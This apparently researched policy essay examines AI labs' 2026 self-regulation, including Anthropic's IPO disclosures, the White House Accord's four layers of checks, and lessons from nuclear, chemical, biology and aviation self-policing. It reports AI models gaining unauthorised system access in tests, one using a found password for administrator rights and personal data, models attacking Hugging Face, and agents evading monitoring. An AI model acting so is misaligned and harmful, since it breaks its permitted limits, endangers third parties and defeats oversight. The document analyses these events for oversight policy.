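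The wording of Anthropic's IPO filing is also cautious. The company ties the existential danger to AI that lacks sufficient safeguards and oversight, and it usually describes an accident as something that could hurt its business. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about the risks to everybody else. Securities law largely explains this, since a prospectus is meant to inform people who might buy the shares.

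Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, makes nearly the opposite complaint to Huang's. He thinks Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and plays the danger down "quite a lot" to sound like a normal company. If he is right, Anthropic softened its warning for investors, which would be surprising if the warning were mainly a way to attract money. Ortutay instead suggests that the combination of enormous risk and enormous potential is in some ways the company's main selling point. The filing is decent evidence that Anthropic doesn't drop its warnings when they become legally awkward, but a list of things that could go wrong doesn't show how likely any of them is.

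The most useful disclosures are factual, because readers can take them seriously without trusting anyone's estimate of the chance of extinction. Anthropic told investors that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, changed system settings and opened someone's personal information.

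### What frightening messages do to people

Research on fear appeals, messages meant to scare people into changing their behaviour, comes mostly from public health. A widely used theory, the extended parallel process model, holds that frightened people may act to reduce the danger if the message also offers a solution, and that otherwise they try to reduce their fear, for example by resisting the message. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy* cites a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) in which health appeals based on this model had positive effects on behaviour.

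In 1953 Janis and Feshbach described three defensive reactions that can make appeals to fear fail, which *Appeal to fear in health care* summarises: people stop paying attention, turn on the person warning them, or deny that the threat matters. Trump's posts contained the last two, although he had political reasons for both.

Frightening people is much easier than changing what they do. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* (Carey, McDermott and Sarma, 2013) pooled 13 experiments with 3,044 participants. Threatening messages had a large effect on fear, with a correlation of 0.64, but earlier studies had disagreed about whether they changed people's driving. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. In the only study that measured behaviour,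 a frightening flipchart about tetanus led to no more vaccinations than a plain one. Hopeful messages may do better. *How can we better frame COVID-19 public health messages?* cites a meta-analysis of 93 studies with 21,656 participants, in which messages about preventing infectious disease persuaded more people when they stressed the benefits of acting.

These findings apply only partly to AI, because someone who fears superintelligence can do little except vote or write to a legislator, while someone who fears tetanus can get vaccinated that afternoon. The theory would therefore predict much denial and avoidance among the public. It would predict better results with executives and politicians, who can act, provided that the warning comes with something for them to do.

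Fewer studies have examined AI warnings themselves. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested critics' frequent claim that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms such as bias and job losses. People exposed to such talk became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), which describes their study, cautions that warnings could still distort what institutions fund and regulate, even if individuals can worry about both.

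A public event can quickly change people's views on AI risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after a talk and a two-sided conversation at Harvard. Their median estimate of the existential risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50 to 70 per cent, and the views of those who knew least about the subject changed most. But the attendees had chosen to come, and their initial median was already far above any of the estimates in the table. The survey also measured only their beliefs, not what they did afterwards.

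*The As-If Machine* (2026) tested a more personal approach, in which people worked with an AI system to write a story about how a distant policy risk might affect their own lives. In two preregistered experiments (the researchers fixed their plans in advance), this made the risks feel closer. It also warns that such stories can draw attention away from the political side of a problem, which would be a serious drawback for a danger that no one can avert alone.

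Critics also often claim that talk of extinction feeds hype and investment, and so speeds up the race. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment and faster development then made people worry. That seems the better explanation for 2023, though it doesn't rule out that the warnings also attracted some investment.

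### Did alarm help companies cooperate?

In 2023 cooperation followed the warnings quickly. Within two months of the extinction statement, seven companies had made their promises to the White House and four had founded the Frontier Model Forum. The statement probably helped, since the heads of rival labs had publicly expressed the same fear by signing it. But it contained no specific demands, so the companies chose promises that suited them. Congress passed no law, and Amodei blames the gridlock partly on the alarmists. His explanation is plausible, but a change of president and the rivalry with China could have produced much the same result.

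Amodei's 2026 essay paired its warning with a first step that executives could take without anyone's permission, which was to bring in embedded evaluators. Altman promised the same day to match it. Research on fear appeals would predict this response to a warning paired with a feasible action, though the summer's hacking incidents had already frightened the same people and may have done more to prompt it. Expressing fear publicly can also help, as in the assurance game, because a lab that sees its rivals admit they are afraid has more reason to believe they will be careful.

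Speaking in public also had drawbacks. The subscribers who sued four labs over an alleged pact to slow down relied on executives' public statements. The warnings also alienated parts of the government whose help the labs needed for any relief from antitrust law and for talks with China. They gave Trump an opponent to attack by name, though he had already made up his mind against regulation.

Alarm can even make a race more attractive. Anyone who warns that AI might become powerful enough to destroy humanity is also saying that it will be extraordinarily powerful, and a politician may hear only the second part. "Whoever wins AI, WINS," Trump wrote a week after Amodei's essay. Ten days later he brought six companies to the White House to sign the Accord. His contempt for the warnings did not prevent a safety agreement, but he chose a voluntary one.

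## What does the White House Accord of September 2026 commit companies to?

The Accord commits six companies to set up four layers of checks on their frontier models and to meet regularly about safety standards. Each company decides when to do this and whom to hire as an auditor, and none has to delay a model that fails a check.

The "super intelligence" in the Accord's name includes the frontier models of 2026, not just some future AI that outperforms everybody, because Trump ordered federal agencies on the day of the signing to use the term instead of "artificial intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a two-page document, one page of which holds the signatures. Trump signed it, as did Sundar Pichai for Google and Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk and Huang for their companies. Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI, as Altman was presenting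 new products at its developer conference that day.

### The four layers

The text starts from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", which Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* quotes. It then sets out the layers:

| Layer | What the company promises | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep them from hacking | Which results are bad enough to require action |
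| Internal team | To have staff check that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems | Whether these staff can overrule the people launching the model |
| External auditor or evaluator | To have an independent outsider assess the same controls | What counts as independent, and how much the outsider may see |
| Board committee | To have independent directors receive reports from all of these people and ensure that problems are fixed | How soon the directors hear, and whether a launch must wait for them |

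The internal controls have the most specific wording. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes a promise to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", a clear response to the summer's incidents. The controls must work during training as well as after release, which matters because the models that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested. The text lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as areas to monitor. It doesn't list automated AI research, one of the four dangers that Amodei wants the law to cover, although the phrase "areas like" lets companies add it.

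The auditor assesses only whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. Accountants assess a control's design separately from its operation, because a badly designed control can work exactly as planned. In June, OpenAI's staff let a test continue after an alarm. The monitoring tool had worked, so an auditor who checked only whether it was working could have passed it.

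### What the text leaves out

webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes or paraphrases nearly all of the text. There is no deadline for any of the layers, no level of danger at which a company must act, and no power for anybody to stop a release. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) adds that there are no repercussions for a company that breaks the agreement. Companies also appear free to choose their own evaluators and to keep the findings private.

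The Accord doesn't define "independent" either. After the collapse of Enron, Congress barred accounting firms from selling many consulting services to the companies they audit, because an auditor with other business to protect may go easy on a client. The Accord contains no such rule. Accenture, one of the evaluators Anthropic has chosen, announced a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to help businesses adopt Claude. That doesn't mean Accenture will be lenient, but an accounting firm in the same position would have to satisfy rules on such conflicts that don't apply to AI evaluators.

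Some of the vagueness is defensible, because six companies with very different products had to agree on a one-page text, and a detailed danger threshold written in 2026 might be useless by 2028. Anthropic ran into this problem with its own policy. But neither a deadline for appointing an auditor nor a promise to publish the auditor's conclusions would go out of date.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards and to update them as models improve. These meetings could widen existing cooperation, because xAI and Nvidia don't belong to the Frontier Model Forum, where the other four signatories already exchange information. The meetings are less likely to produce an agreement on the pace of development, because the accord doesn't mention it and Trump's signature gives the companies no protection from antitrust law if they discuss it.

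The signatories conceded that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time, and said they were committed to the steps whether or not a law required them. Tom's Hardware reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson attended the meeting. A law that codified only these steps could punish one company for having no auditor, while allowing another to release a model whose controls its auditor had found to be broken.

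### An auditor finds a fault a week before launch

Suppose that a week before a lab plans to launch a model, its external auditor finds a fault in the monitor that is supposed to catch AI agents going onto the internet without permission. The monitor has been skipping one test run in five.

The auditor reports the fault to the engineers who run the monitor and to the internal team that checks their work. The board committee should hear about it too, since it receives the external auditor's reports. The Accord sets no timetable for those reports, so the directors could learn of the fault that evening or at a quarterly meeting two months later.

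The engineers can repair the monitor, though perhaps not within a week. The Accord requires both the internal team and the committee to ensure that it is fixed, but doesn't require the repair to be finished before the launch. The chief executive could therefore launch on Monday, let the engineers finish the repair a month later, and keep every promise in the text.

A board can do more than the Accord requires. It normally appoints the chief executive, and most companies would find it hard to ignore a board committee that objected strongly. Meta could do so more easily, because Zuckerberg holds a majority of the shareholder votes and can replace directors who defy him. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that its board's safety committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. The Accord could have required all six companies to give their directors this power.

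Probably nobody outside the company would know about the fault. The auditor's contract determines whether it may speak publicly. METR's terms at Anthropic would let it publish a finding like this, subject to some redactions, but an auditor with an ordinary confidentiality clause could at most resign. Rival labs would hear of the fault only if the company chose to mention it at one of the regular meetings.

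The Accord doesn't require the company to tell the government either. In August, officials met Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia to discuss a separate framework for the government to review frontier models before launch, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026). If such a review were happening that week, an official might find out about the monitor. The public still couldn't find out, because the participants had no plans to release the details.

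Customers would see a product arrive on schedule. The company might publish a model card, but a card usually describes how the model behaves, and this fault is in the monitor. Unless an agent got past the monitor and did visible damage, there would be no incident to report.

Even so, the Accord would improve on what happened at OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack, when two employees warned executives who wanted to release models on time. A committee that receives reports from the people running the controls lets such warnings bypass the executives. Directors who ignore a written warning also take a legal risk, because shareholders in many American companies can sue directors who knowingly disregard signs of serious trouble. Those suits are hard to win, but few directors would want to be named in one.

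### From public promises to internal checks

The Accord and the White House commitments of 2023 have surprisingly little in common:

| | 2023 commitments | 2026 Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | Seven at first, sixteen in the end | Six at the signing |
| Models covered | Above a stated level of power | "Frontier models", with no definition |
| Outsiders' role | Attack the model to find dangers | Assess the company's controls |
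| Board's role | None | An independent committee |
| Reports to the public | One for each significant new model within scope | None |
| Contact between companies | "Work toward" sharing information on risks | Regular meetings on standards |
| Model theft, bounties, watermarks | A promise on each | No specific promise |
| How long it lasts | Until regulation covers the same issues | No end date |

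The Accord is about who checks whom inside a company, whereas the 2023 promises were largely about what a company would show or give to others, such as a safety report or a tool for recognising AI-made images. This is a gain, because the 2023 text gave directors no role and did not provide for outsiders to examine a company's procedures. Such an examination can find problems that attacking a finished model can't reveal, such as staff ignoring alarms.

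The Accord's wording is also firmer than that of the 2023 promises. A company could "work toward" sharing information for years without sharing any, but the Accord commits it to having an external auditor, which is easier to verify. However, outsiders have less public evidence to work with. Wang and colleagues could score sixteen companies on the 2023 promises because some of those promises required public documents. Anyone scoring companies on the Accord in the same way would depend on what the companies chose to disclose.

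The older promises may fill part of this gap, because they presumably still apply. The five signatories of the Accord other than xAI all made these promises, which commit them to publishing a safety report on each significant new model.

### What banks learned about layered checks

Banks organise their controls in a similar way, called the three lines of defence. The traders and lenders who take risks are responsible for controlling them. A separate risk and compliance department watches the traders and lenders, and internal auditors check everybody's work and report to the board. An external auditor and government supervisors add outside checks. The Accord includes rough equivalents of all of these except the supervisors.

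The attraction of the Accord's four layers is that a mistake has to get past several groups of people. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each layer misses one fault in five. If the layers fail independently, all four miss the same fault only 0.2⁴ of the time, or about once in 600 cases. But if all four rely on the same computer logs, and one fault in ten never appears in them, about 10 per cent of faults get through, more than sixty times as many. The problem is realistic for AI companies because, if an agent can avoid the company's monitoring, the internal team, the auditor and the directors may all be reading the same incomplete record.

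The layers can also weaken each other when each group assumes that another has done the difficult part. A British parliamentary commission on banking standards concluded in 2013 that the three lines had given banks a false sense of security. Responsibility was blurred, and risk and audit staff often lacked the standing to challenge the people who brought in the money. An AI lab could easily have the same problem if a small checking team has to tell the company's best-known researchers to delay their launch.

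The American bank Wells Fargo had all these layers when its staff, under pressure to meet sales targets, opened perhaps two million accounts that customers had not asked for. Regulators used their legal powers to fine it $185 million in 2016. But the case also complicates the argument for putting government examiners inside AI companies, because federal examiners already worked inside Wells Fargo. In 2010 they learned of hundreds of employee complaints and did not follow them up properly.

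*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes such examiners anyway, drawing on federal oversight of large financial institutions and nuclear plants. Its better idea may be to have government agencies first publish a common scale of AI hazards, with required safeguards for each level, which the examiners would then check companies against. Under the Accord, auditors can check each company only against its own intentions.

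### "Morally binding", or only "a start"?

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", compared it to a constitution and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". A moral obligation can affect how executives behave, especially when they have signed alongside a president, but shame works best when other people can see the breach, and in the example of the faulty monitor they couldn't. TechSpot reports that Trump also promised a board to oversee the safety of AI tools, without naming any members. He may have meant the committees of directors that each company promised to set up.

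Sacks's view that the companies were "accepting responsibility" fairly describes the text, which makes each company responsible for developing AI safely. This might also have legal consequences that he didn't mention. If a model caused damage and the victims sued, a company that had promised an independent auditor and never hired one would struggle to persuade a court that it took reasonable care. But somebody would first have to suffer harm and then discover what the company had failed to do.

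Amodei told reporters that the Accord was only "a start". At the meeting he was more cheerful, saying that if the companies worked with the president, "we can win safely" (quoted in Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, 2026). But the Accord left out the coordinated limit on speed that he had requested seventeen days earlier. In November Amodei wrote that the Accord "advocated similar steps" to Anthropic's embedded evaluators. That overstates the similarity, because the text requires a company to "partner with" an outsider, and an auditor who visited for one week a year would arguably satisfy it.

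Independent observers were less impressed. Basu summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*", and TechSpot concluded that the agreement relies largely on companies policing themselves. Both object to what happens when the four layers fail, which the Accord does not address, but neither account shows that the layers are worthless.

Microsoft, which was not among the six signatories, proposed a stronger version that December in *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026). Like the Accord, it combines checks inside a company with independent assessment, but it adds mandatory government testing before the most advanced models are released. Outside scrutiny would also increase with the risk, whereas the Accord applies the same four layers to every frontier model. Microsoft has a commercial interest in this proposal, since rules for the most advanced models would probably burden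 its rivals more. The proposal would still change the outcome in the example if the tests covered a company's monitoring as well as its model, because an official would know about the fault before Monday and could refuse to approve the launch.

### What the signatories had done by December

The clearest evidence of action is at Anthropic, where embedded evaluators fit the Accord's promise of an external evaluator. But METR's staff had started work there before anyone signed the Accord, so little of the credit for this arrangement belongs to it.

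The same difficulty arises with the meetings, because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were already discussing a joint standards body before the Accord. All six companies could meet through that body if its three founders let in Meta, xAI and Nvidia. OpenAI has also extended its agent monitoring, as the Accord calls for, but it had strong reasons to do so anyway.

A signatory could have done much more, or nothing at all, without the public knowing, because the Accord doesn't require a company to name its auditor, list the directors on its committee or announce a meeting. A senator could find out much of this by writing to the six companies. That approach worked fairly well for Senator Warner after the 2024 accord on election deepfakes.

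xAI is probably the company to watch. It had not signed the 2023 commitments, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no procedure connecting a breach of its danger thresholds to a decision about release. A capable outside auditor, reporting to directors who were willing to delay a launch, would be a real change there. But xAI now belongs to SpaceX, so those directors would presumably sit on SpaceX's board, and Musk controls SpaceX.

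## How has self-regulation worked in other dangerous industries?

Other industries promised to police themselves before the companies that signed the Accord did. American nuclear operators have done it since 1979, with considerable success. Chemical companies began in 1989, and the most careful study of their programme found that members' plants polluted more than comparable plants whose owners had not joined. In the 1970s, biologists paused some of their own experiments, and pilots began reporting their mistakes to a neutral agency. Self-regulation has worked best where an outsider could punish anyone who ignored it, and AI companies face less threat of such punishment than any of these groups.

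| Case | Agreement | Checks | Cost of a breach | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Standards above the legal minimum | Visiting teams of specialists and other operators' staff | Pressure from fellow executives, dearer insurance, a report to the regulator | Safer, more reliable plants, though other causes contributed |
| Chemicals | More than 100 management practices | Each company itself; outside certifiers from 2005 | Almost nothing | More pollution than at comparable plants; fewer accidents at first |
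| Genetic engineering | A pause, then containment rules | Colleagues at first, then university committees and the funder | Loss of federal grants | Scientists kept to the pause, and the feared harm did not appear |
| Aviation: shared reports | Pilots and airlines disclose mistakes | NASA, with a regulator behind it | Loss of protection from penalties | A large fall in fatal accidents, with other causes too |
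| Aviation: Boeing 737 MAX | Boeing staff certify parts of the aircraft for the regulator | Boeing employees, under light supervision | Little until two aircraft had crashed | 346 deaths |

### Nuclear power

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission concluded that obeying the regulations was not enough and told the industry to set and enforce its own standards. By the end of the year, the electricity companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about it *Hostages of Each Other* because one more accident at any plant could have ruined every company.

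INPO sends teams into each plant to watch the staff work, question them and compare what they see with INPO's standards. The operator gets a written report and an overall numerical rating. INPO has about 375 staff and a budget of about $110 million, according to its own account in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). About a third of its technical staff are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and it expected operators to lend another 650 people for short visits in 2025. By comparison, the Frontier Model Forum's revenue in 2025 was $3 million.

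If an operator ignores INPO, INPO's chief executive speaks to the operator's chief executive, then if necessary to the operator's board, and can finally suspend the operator's membership. Ratings also affect what members pay for insurance, and the industry's mutual insurer receives the full reports. If INPO learns that a plant has broken federal rules and the operator hasn't reported it, INPO must make sure the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) finds out. Rees describes another sanction, an annual meeting where chief executives see how everyone's plants scored.

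Embarrassment alone was not enough at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO had criticised its management for years without much effect. In March 1987 the NRC learned that operators were sleeping on duty and shut the plant. INPO's president then wrote a scathing assessment of the company, and its two most senior executives left early in 1988. INPO's judgement clearly carried weight, but only after the regulator had closed the plant.

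American plants have become much more reliable since 1979. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) cites a 1998 MIT model in which INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's inspections are "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". INPO's share of the improvement is harder to determine, because every operator joined, leaving no comparison group, and the NRC also tightened its rules after the 1979 accident. Neither body caught the corrosion at Davis-Besse in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten through more than 15 centimetres of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving a lining about one centimetre thick to hold in the pressure.

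INPO keeps its reports secret so that plant staff will speak frankly, but this leaves the public less informed. *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. It did find that about twelve times in two years, the NRC had dropped a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately. People living near the plants might not have known about problems that the operators knew about.

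A regulator can also rely too heavily on self-regulation. In 1982 the NRC cut back its special inspections of plant management because INPO was doing something similar. Nieh now justifies plans for fewer inspections partly by citing the industry's strong safety culture, just as some newcomers are hesitating to join INPO. Camacho found that only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors belonged to INPO's programme for suppliers. An adviser to one of the others said it was too early to commit because the company didn't yet know how the NRC would oversee small reactors. If the NRC cuts inspections because INPO is strong, and start-ups choose not to join INPO, which is voluntary, some new reactors could get less oversight from both.

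### Chemicals

In December 1984 gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Americans already had a poor opinion of chemical companies, and it got worse. Polls showed that most people didn't distinguish one company from another. In October 1989 the industry's trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes six codes that members had to follow, which listed over 100 management practices but set no targets for results. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no minimum, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company graded its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the form. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove,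 but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

A 1992 experiment by campaigners suggests that some members did not take the codes seriously. The campaigners telephoned 192 participating plants and asked nine questions about safety and environmental policies that members had promised to make public. Based on figures in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014), only about one plant in ten answered all nine.

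King and Lenox could measure the programme's effect on pollution because federal law makes factories report their toxic emissions. They used reports from 3,606 chemical plants between 1987 and 1996 and weighted each substance by how dangerous it was, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size, separately for each branch of the industry and each year, and counted a plant as dirty for its type if it emitted more than predicted.

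Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to be members, and members then improved more slowly than other companies. The second result is uncertain because it lost statistical significance when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. This happened partly because few companies joined or left during the period, and the method relies on such changes. King and Lenox were more confident that members had not improved faster. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, so an association that looked only at its members' totals could have claimed that the programme had succeeded.

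Companies choose whether to join Responsible Care, so simply comparing members with non-members is risky. A company might join because its plants are unusually hard to clean up, which would make the programme look less effective than it was. In the working paper *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger address this by using the pressure a company faces at its other plants. Suppose that officials in New Jersey press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant there. Dow now has more reason to join, since it has to do some of the work anyway, but the pressure shouldn't directly change what a Dow plant in Louisiana emits. The pressure therefore works a little like a random push to join, and researchers can use emissions from the plants elsewhere to estimate the effect of membership.

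The published version, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), applied this approach to 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent relative to comparable plants outside the programme. Pollution was falling by about 4 per cent a year across the industry, so joining cancelled nearly four years of progress. The method relies on the questionable assumption that Dow doesn't carry cleaner techniques from New Jersey to Louisiana. But if Dow did, membership would probably look better than it really was, so this weakness doesn't explain the higher pollution.

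King and Lenox suggest that joining the programme might do harm because membership acts as a smoke screen, making careful and careless companies look alike. Regulators and campaigners then find it harder to single out the worst, and a company under less pressure may try less hard.

The programme did better on accidents than on pollution, at least early on. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69 per cent, though another of their methods gave only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The difference from pollution makes sense, since an explosion damages the company's own plant and injures its own staff, while emissions drift over to the neighbours. But Li and colleagues found no significant benefit between 1995 and 2010, either because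 the gains came early or because the rest of the industry caught up.

The association eventually accepted that self-grading wasn't working. In 2002 it approved certification by independent auditors, which became compulsory in 2005. Critics of voluntary programmes usually ask for this reform, but *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019), which followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, found no discernible average effect on emissions. A later version of Li, Khanna and Vidovic's study, *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents either.

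The most likely explanation is that the auditors certified how a company managed its safety and environmental work, not how much it polluted, so a company with weak targets and excellent paperwork could pass. An auditor under the Accord would also mostly be checking how a company manages its work rather than the results.

### Genetic engineering

By 1974 biologists could cut DNA from one organism and splice it into another. Some worried that a harmless gut bacterium might acquire a gene from a cancer virus and spread. That July, Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment until somebody had assessed the danger. One would give bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other would give them DNA from animal viruses.

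The pause had no inspectors or penalties, yet Berg later recalled that all scientists observed it. It helped that the request was narrow and clearly temporary. Few laboratories could do the work, and their members mostly knew one another. Cheating would also have gained a scientist little, because journals publish methods along with results, so publishing a forbidden experiment would have revealed the violation.

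In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to resume recombinant DNA research. They agreed to match the precautions to the risk of each experiment. Low-risk work could go ahead on an ordinary bench, riskier work needed sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside, and the most dangerous experiments would wait.

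This lasted because the main American funder, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), adopted it. In June 1976 the NIH issued guidelines based on the Asilomar scheme and made them a condition of its grants. Universities set up committees to approve experiments, and scientists who broke the rules could lose all their research funding. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California gave two patients altered genes without his university's approval, and the NIH took away some of his funding.

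The guidelines did not bind private companies, which followed them voluntarily. Some local governments thought that wasn't enough, and in 1977 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the NIH rules compulsory for everybody in the city. Congress debated several bills and passed none, while the NIH relaxed its guidelines as experiments suggested that most of the early fears had been exaggerated. The danger turned out to be small, so the scientists lost little by pausing. That doesn't make the pause a mistake, since nobody could have known in 1974 how small the danger was.

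AI companies differ from these biologists in ways that make self-regulation harder. When Berg wrote his letter, hardly anybody had a commercial stake in the research; Genentech, the first big company in the field, was not founded until 1976. AI companies have investors, customers and rivals, and they can hide a training run much more easily than a biologist could hide a publication. They also have no equivalent of the NIH. A few investors, cloud companies and chip suppliers could in theory attach safety conditions to what they provide, but many of them profit when AI companies move faster.

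### Aviation

OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, cited airlines as a precedent for the labs' safety talks. Aviation has one example that supports his comparison and one that weakens it.

In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and just missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

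The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by setting up a scheme for reporting such near misses, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. So in 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, began to collect the reports instead. NASA removes names before sharing what it learns. A pilot who reports an unintentional breach within ten days normally escapes a penalty, though this protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

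Airlines, manufacturers, unions and the FAA went further in the late 1990s by forming the Commercial Aviation Safety Team. It studied the most common causes of fatal crashes and chose remedies that its members adopted voluntarily. By the team's own estimate, the risk of dying on an American commercial flight fell by 83 per cent in ten years. Binding rules also contributed, because the FAA required equipment that warns pilots of high ground. After a deadly crash in February 2009, almost sixteen years passed before another American passenger airliner crashed with heavy loss of life.

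The AI industry could copy the reporting scheme fairly cheaply. A lab that admits to an accident has no such protection, and pilots would not have written to NASA if reports had been followed by anything like the export controls that came after Amazon's warning about Anthropic. An AI scheme would need a recipient that neither competes with the labs nor punishes them. It would probably collect fewer useful reports than the aviation scheme, because airlines make thousands of similar flights a day, while a lab's next model may fail in ways that the last one couldn't.

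Self-regulation worked badly for the Boeing 737 MAX. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let manufacturers' employees certify parts of new aircraft on its behalf, because it lacks the staff to check everything and the manufacturers know their designs best. For the MAX, Boeing added software that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically based on a single sensor. Boeing made the software more powerful during development, and important FAA officials did not know. The FAA also agreed to leave the software out of the pilots' manual. Two MAX aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

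Boeing had launched the MAX in a hurry after Airbus began winning orders for a more efficient rival. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training, so a finding that the new software required it would have been expensive. Congressional investigators later published an internal survey from 2016 in which 39 per cent of the Boeing employees who did certification work reported undue pressure. In 2020 Congress tightened the FAA's control over these employees and made it an offence for managers to interfere with them.

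The two OpenAI employees who warned executives before the Hugging Face attack were in a similar position. METR's embedded evaluators are not Anthropic employees, so they are better placed than Boeing's certifiers were. But Boeing's certifiers worked under a regulator that could ground the aircraft, and eventually did.

### Would these conditions hold for AI?

King and Lenox attribute much of INPO's success to its small membership, the weak competition between its members and the backing of a regulator. King adds in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, published by the Tuck School of Business, that effective programmes need impartial evaluation and a forum for revising the rules. AI companies meet some of these conditions better than the chemical companies did, but they meet hardly any as well as the nuclear operators.

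AI companies partly share one another's fate, because an attack by one company's AI agents can lead to new laws for all of them. But a scandal at one company can also help its rivals, since customers can switch AI providers in an afternoon. In 1979, by contrast, most electricity companies had regional monopolies, so they couldn't win customers from a disgraced neighbour.

Companies that share only a reputation may also protect that reputation instead of the public. King and Lenox point out that fishermen who overfish soon catch less, whereas a trade association can respond to anger about pollution by trying to change public opinion rather than by polluting less. AI labs that mainly fear regulation have the same choice, because a signing ceremony may calm legislators as effectively as better tests would.

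Congress gave nuclear operators a direct financial stake in each other's safety. If an accident at any American reactor causes enough damage, the owners of all the other reactors must help pay for it, and their share can exceed $150 million per reactor. AI labs that had to help pay for each other's accidents would presumably take more interest in each other's testing.

INPO's inspections are difficult for the AI industry to copy. INPO's teams know what a well-run plant looks like, but AI evaluators often have no equivalent standard, and METR's team at Anthropic is tiny by comparison. INPO also borrows many of its inspectors from other operators, who promise not to use what they learn for competitive advantage. Musk's proposal to let labs examine each other's models would require a similar promise, which would be much harder to keep when the secrets are worth billions.

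Outsiders also need figures that the companies don't control. Researchers could show that Responsible Care was failing only because the law required both members and non-members to report their emissions. King and Lenox thought a study like theirs would be "almost impossible" in many industries, and AI is currently one of them.

Who runs the inspecting body also matters. INPO does not lobby for nuclear power, to protect its credibility, whereas Responsible Care belonged to a trade association whose original purpose was to fend off regulation. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the presidential commission investigating it asked whether the oil industry could create a body like INPO "as a supplement to government oversight", as quoted in Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. The industry set up its new safety centre inside its main lobbying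 organisation. Most of the Frontier Model Forum's directors have policy jobs at their companies, so a standards body for AI would do better as a new organisation, separate from the Forum.

The threat of expulsion from an industry body has little effect unless expulsion would harm the company. A nuclear operator that broke with INPO would alarm its insurer, and federal law doesn't let it run a reactor uninsured. A chemical company expelled from Responsible Care would have lost the use of a logo and access to some meetings. An AI lab expelled from the Forum today would lose some warnings about jailbreaks, which would make its models less safe, but it could keep selling them. Insurers might eventually put more pressure on AI labs, if they can cover a catastrophe at all.

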